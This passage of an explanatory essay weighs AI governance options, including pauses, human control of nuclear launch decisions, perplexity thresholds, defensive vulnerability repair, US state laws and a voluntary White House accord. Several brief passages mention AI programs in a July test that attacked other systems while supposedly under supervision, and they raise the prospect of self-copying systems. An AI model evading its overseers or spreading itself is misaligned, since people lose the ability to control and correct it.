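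Some people who favour slowing down think the companies' pauses are far too short to help. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks only an international agreement would work. He would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that the United States is serious. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

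If Lifland is right about how many years the work needs, his point about the length of the lead is hard to answer, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that number. If the work needs only an extra year or two, as Amodei suggests, a slowdown in democratic countries might provide much of that time, but even a year or two is longer than the lead he describes.

### Limits that give up little

The laser ban worked partly because armies lost little by accepting it. The clearest equivalent for AI is keeping people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the same principle when they met in Peru. Russia had made no similar public commitment by then.

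Leaders give up almost nothing by accepting this limit, since few of them would want a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval. The limit is also fairly clear. But these are political statements with no inspections, and they leave out much of the danger. If software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, a person still makes the decision, but bases it on a false report. The British, French and American commitment is somewhat broader, because it also covers actions critical to informing the decision.

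Full recursive self-improvement would be harder to renounce than mirror organisms, because AI companies are already moving toward it and profiting at each step. Mirror organisms are easy to renounce because nobody would have to stop doing anything today. That also seems true of full recursive self-improvement, since Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor without people. But it is hard to say at which step human involvement stops being real, as it would if an engineer approved a thousand changes a day without reading them.

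OpenAI proposes a numerical limit instead. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their systems passed successive thresholds of capability, and the company considers perplexity the most promising basis for those thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *N* is the number of words or word fragments in a test and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came at position *i*, then

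perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Perplexity falls as a model's predictions improve. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5.

A number would help regulators, but perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into fragments, so companies would need a common test before anyone could compare their results. It also measures prediction rather than danger, and two models with the same score might differ greatly in what they can do with a web browser and a set of tools. The eye specialist at the laser talks objected to visual acuity on similar grounds. The delegates kept the number but added a description, and OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other tests.

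### Repairing software without a date

Advance repair looks more promising, at least against cyberattacks. Owners have a strong interest in fixing their own systems, and AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI for this defensive work in a competition that ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

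In 2026 Anthropic used its delay to look for weaknesses in its own systems and reported finding and fixing more than 18,000. The company didn't say in the published summaries how many were serious. It is also replacing outside software components with its own, which few other firms could afford.

The task is less well defined than it was in the 1990s. Programmers then were looking for one kind of error, whereas security flaws come in many kinds and new code keeps adding more. A published fix can also show attackers where to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Much of the internet relies on free software maintained by volunteers, who would make the fixes mostly for other people's benefit.

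There is also no fixed date. The closest equivalent is the time between one company discovering that its model can find flaws on a large scale and others being able to do the same. By Amodei's figures, defenders would have a few months before another American company caught up, and perhaps 6 to 12 months before a Chinese company did. In the 1990s, GAO expected Year 2000 testing alone to take federal agencies more than a year.

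A company can lengthen this period by holding a model back. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that doing so had probably lost the company a significant part of its lead. But the company's competitors determine how long the advantage lasts, and defenders may not know it has ended until an attack succeeds.

Encryption needs an early start because replacing a standard everywhere takes years. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major encryption standards. Three days later the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries of this kind did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". That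 is reassuring for now, but owners of affected systems would need to start replacing the standards well before a threat became immediate.

### What governments did next

The strongest rules on frontier AI come from outside the US federal government. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to society, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

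These laws are preemptive governance because they bind companies before any large-scale harm, but the American ones demand little. A developer largely writes its own safety plan, and publishing a plan is much easier than delaying a model. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that has just raised $81.3 billion.

The federal government preferred persuasion. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. An executive order came with the accord, and the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White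 House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but he doesn't share the fears of losing control of AI and says nobody can hold back its development, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place, and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

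The controls address what went wrong in July, and having dates is better than having none. But the companies face no legal penalty for missing the dates. The published milestones also don't specify what an auditor could do after finding an unsafe model, whereas the NIH could at least end a grant.

Amodei says voluntary action isn't enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. He wants Congress to let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also welcomes a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Members of Congress are still arguing over whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would prevent a weak national law from overriding California's.

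### The case for not restricting early

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. Even if AI improves suddenly in the laboratory, they argue, its effects elsewhere will be gradual enough for people to notice problems and correct them.

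They also distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no accepted theory from which to calculate them. A government that restricts AI on the strength of such estimates could cause large and certain losses to prevent something that was never going to happen. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies could even increase the danger, because a failure or abuse at one of them would affect everyone who depended on it.

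The lost benefits could be large. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI leads to a treatment that saves a million lives a year, and a six-week pause delays it by six weeks, about 115,000 more people would die. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow adoption weakens this objection. If trials, regulators and hospitals cause most of the wait, a short delay in training one model might hardly change when patients get the treatment.

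Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. For attacks by AI-assisted hackers, that means repairing software, limiting what each program can access and keeping backups. For biological weapons, it could mean better detection of outbreaks. These measures help even if the attacker uses a model that no American law covers, or if the feared disaster never comes. Quiggin had similar confidence in recovery when he argued for fixing many Year 2000 faults after they appeared.

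The July incident provides some evidence for each side. It did little damage, which suggests that existing defences could cope. But the attackers were programs that their own developer was supposed to be supervising, and the danger came from a test that OpenAI had set up to measure it.

Resilience works best when the first failure is small enough to learn from. It would help much less with an engineered epidemic, or with a system that copies itself faster than people can remove it, because most of the harm would have to be prevented in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will develop quickly enough to create the second danger. Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it helps to build its successors. METR's finding supports his claim about the speed of development inside one company, but it doesn't show how quickly the results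 will spread or how much harm they could do.

The two sides disagree less about what to do first. Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and making companies disclose more, since these reduce uncertainty without stopping anyone's research. Amodei's proposed law begins with risk assessments and public reports of serious incidents. They disagree mainly about his later steps, the waiting period and the power to block a model, which would delay useful systems as well as dangerous ones.
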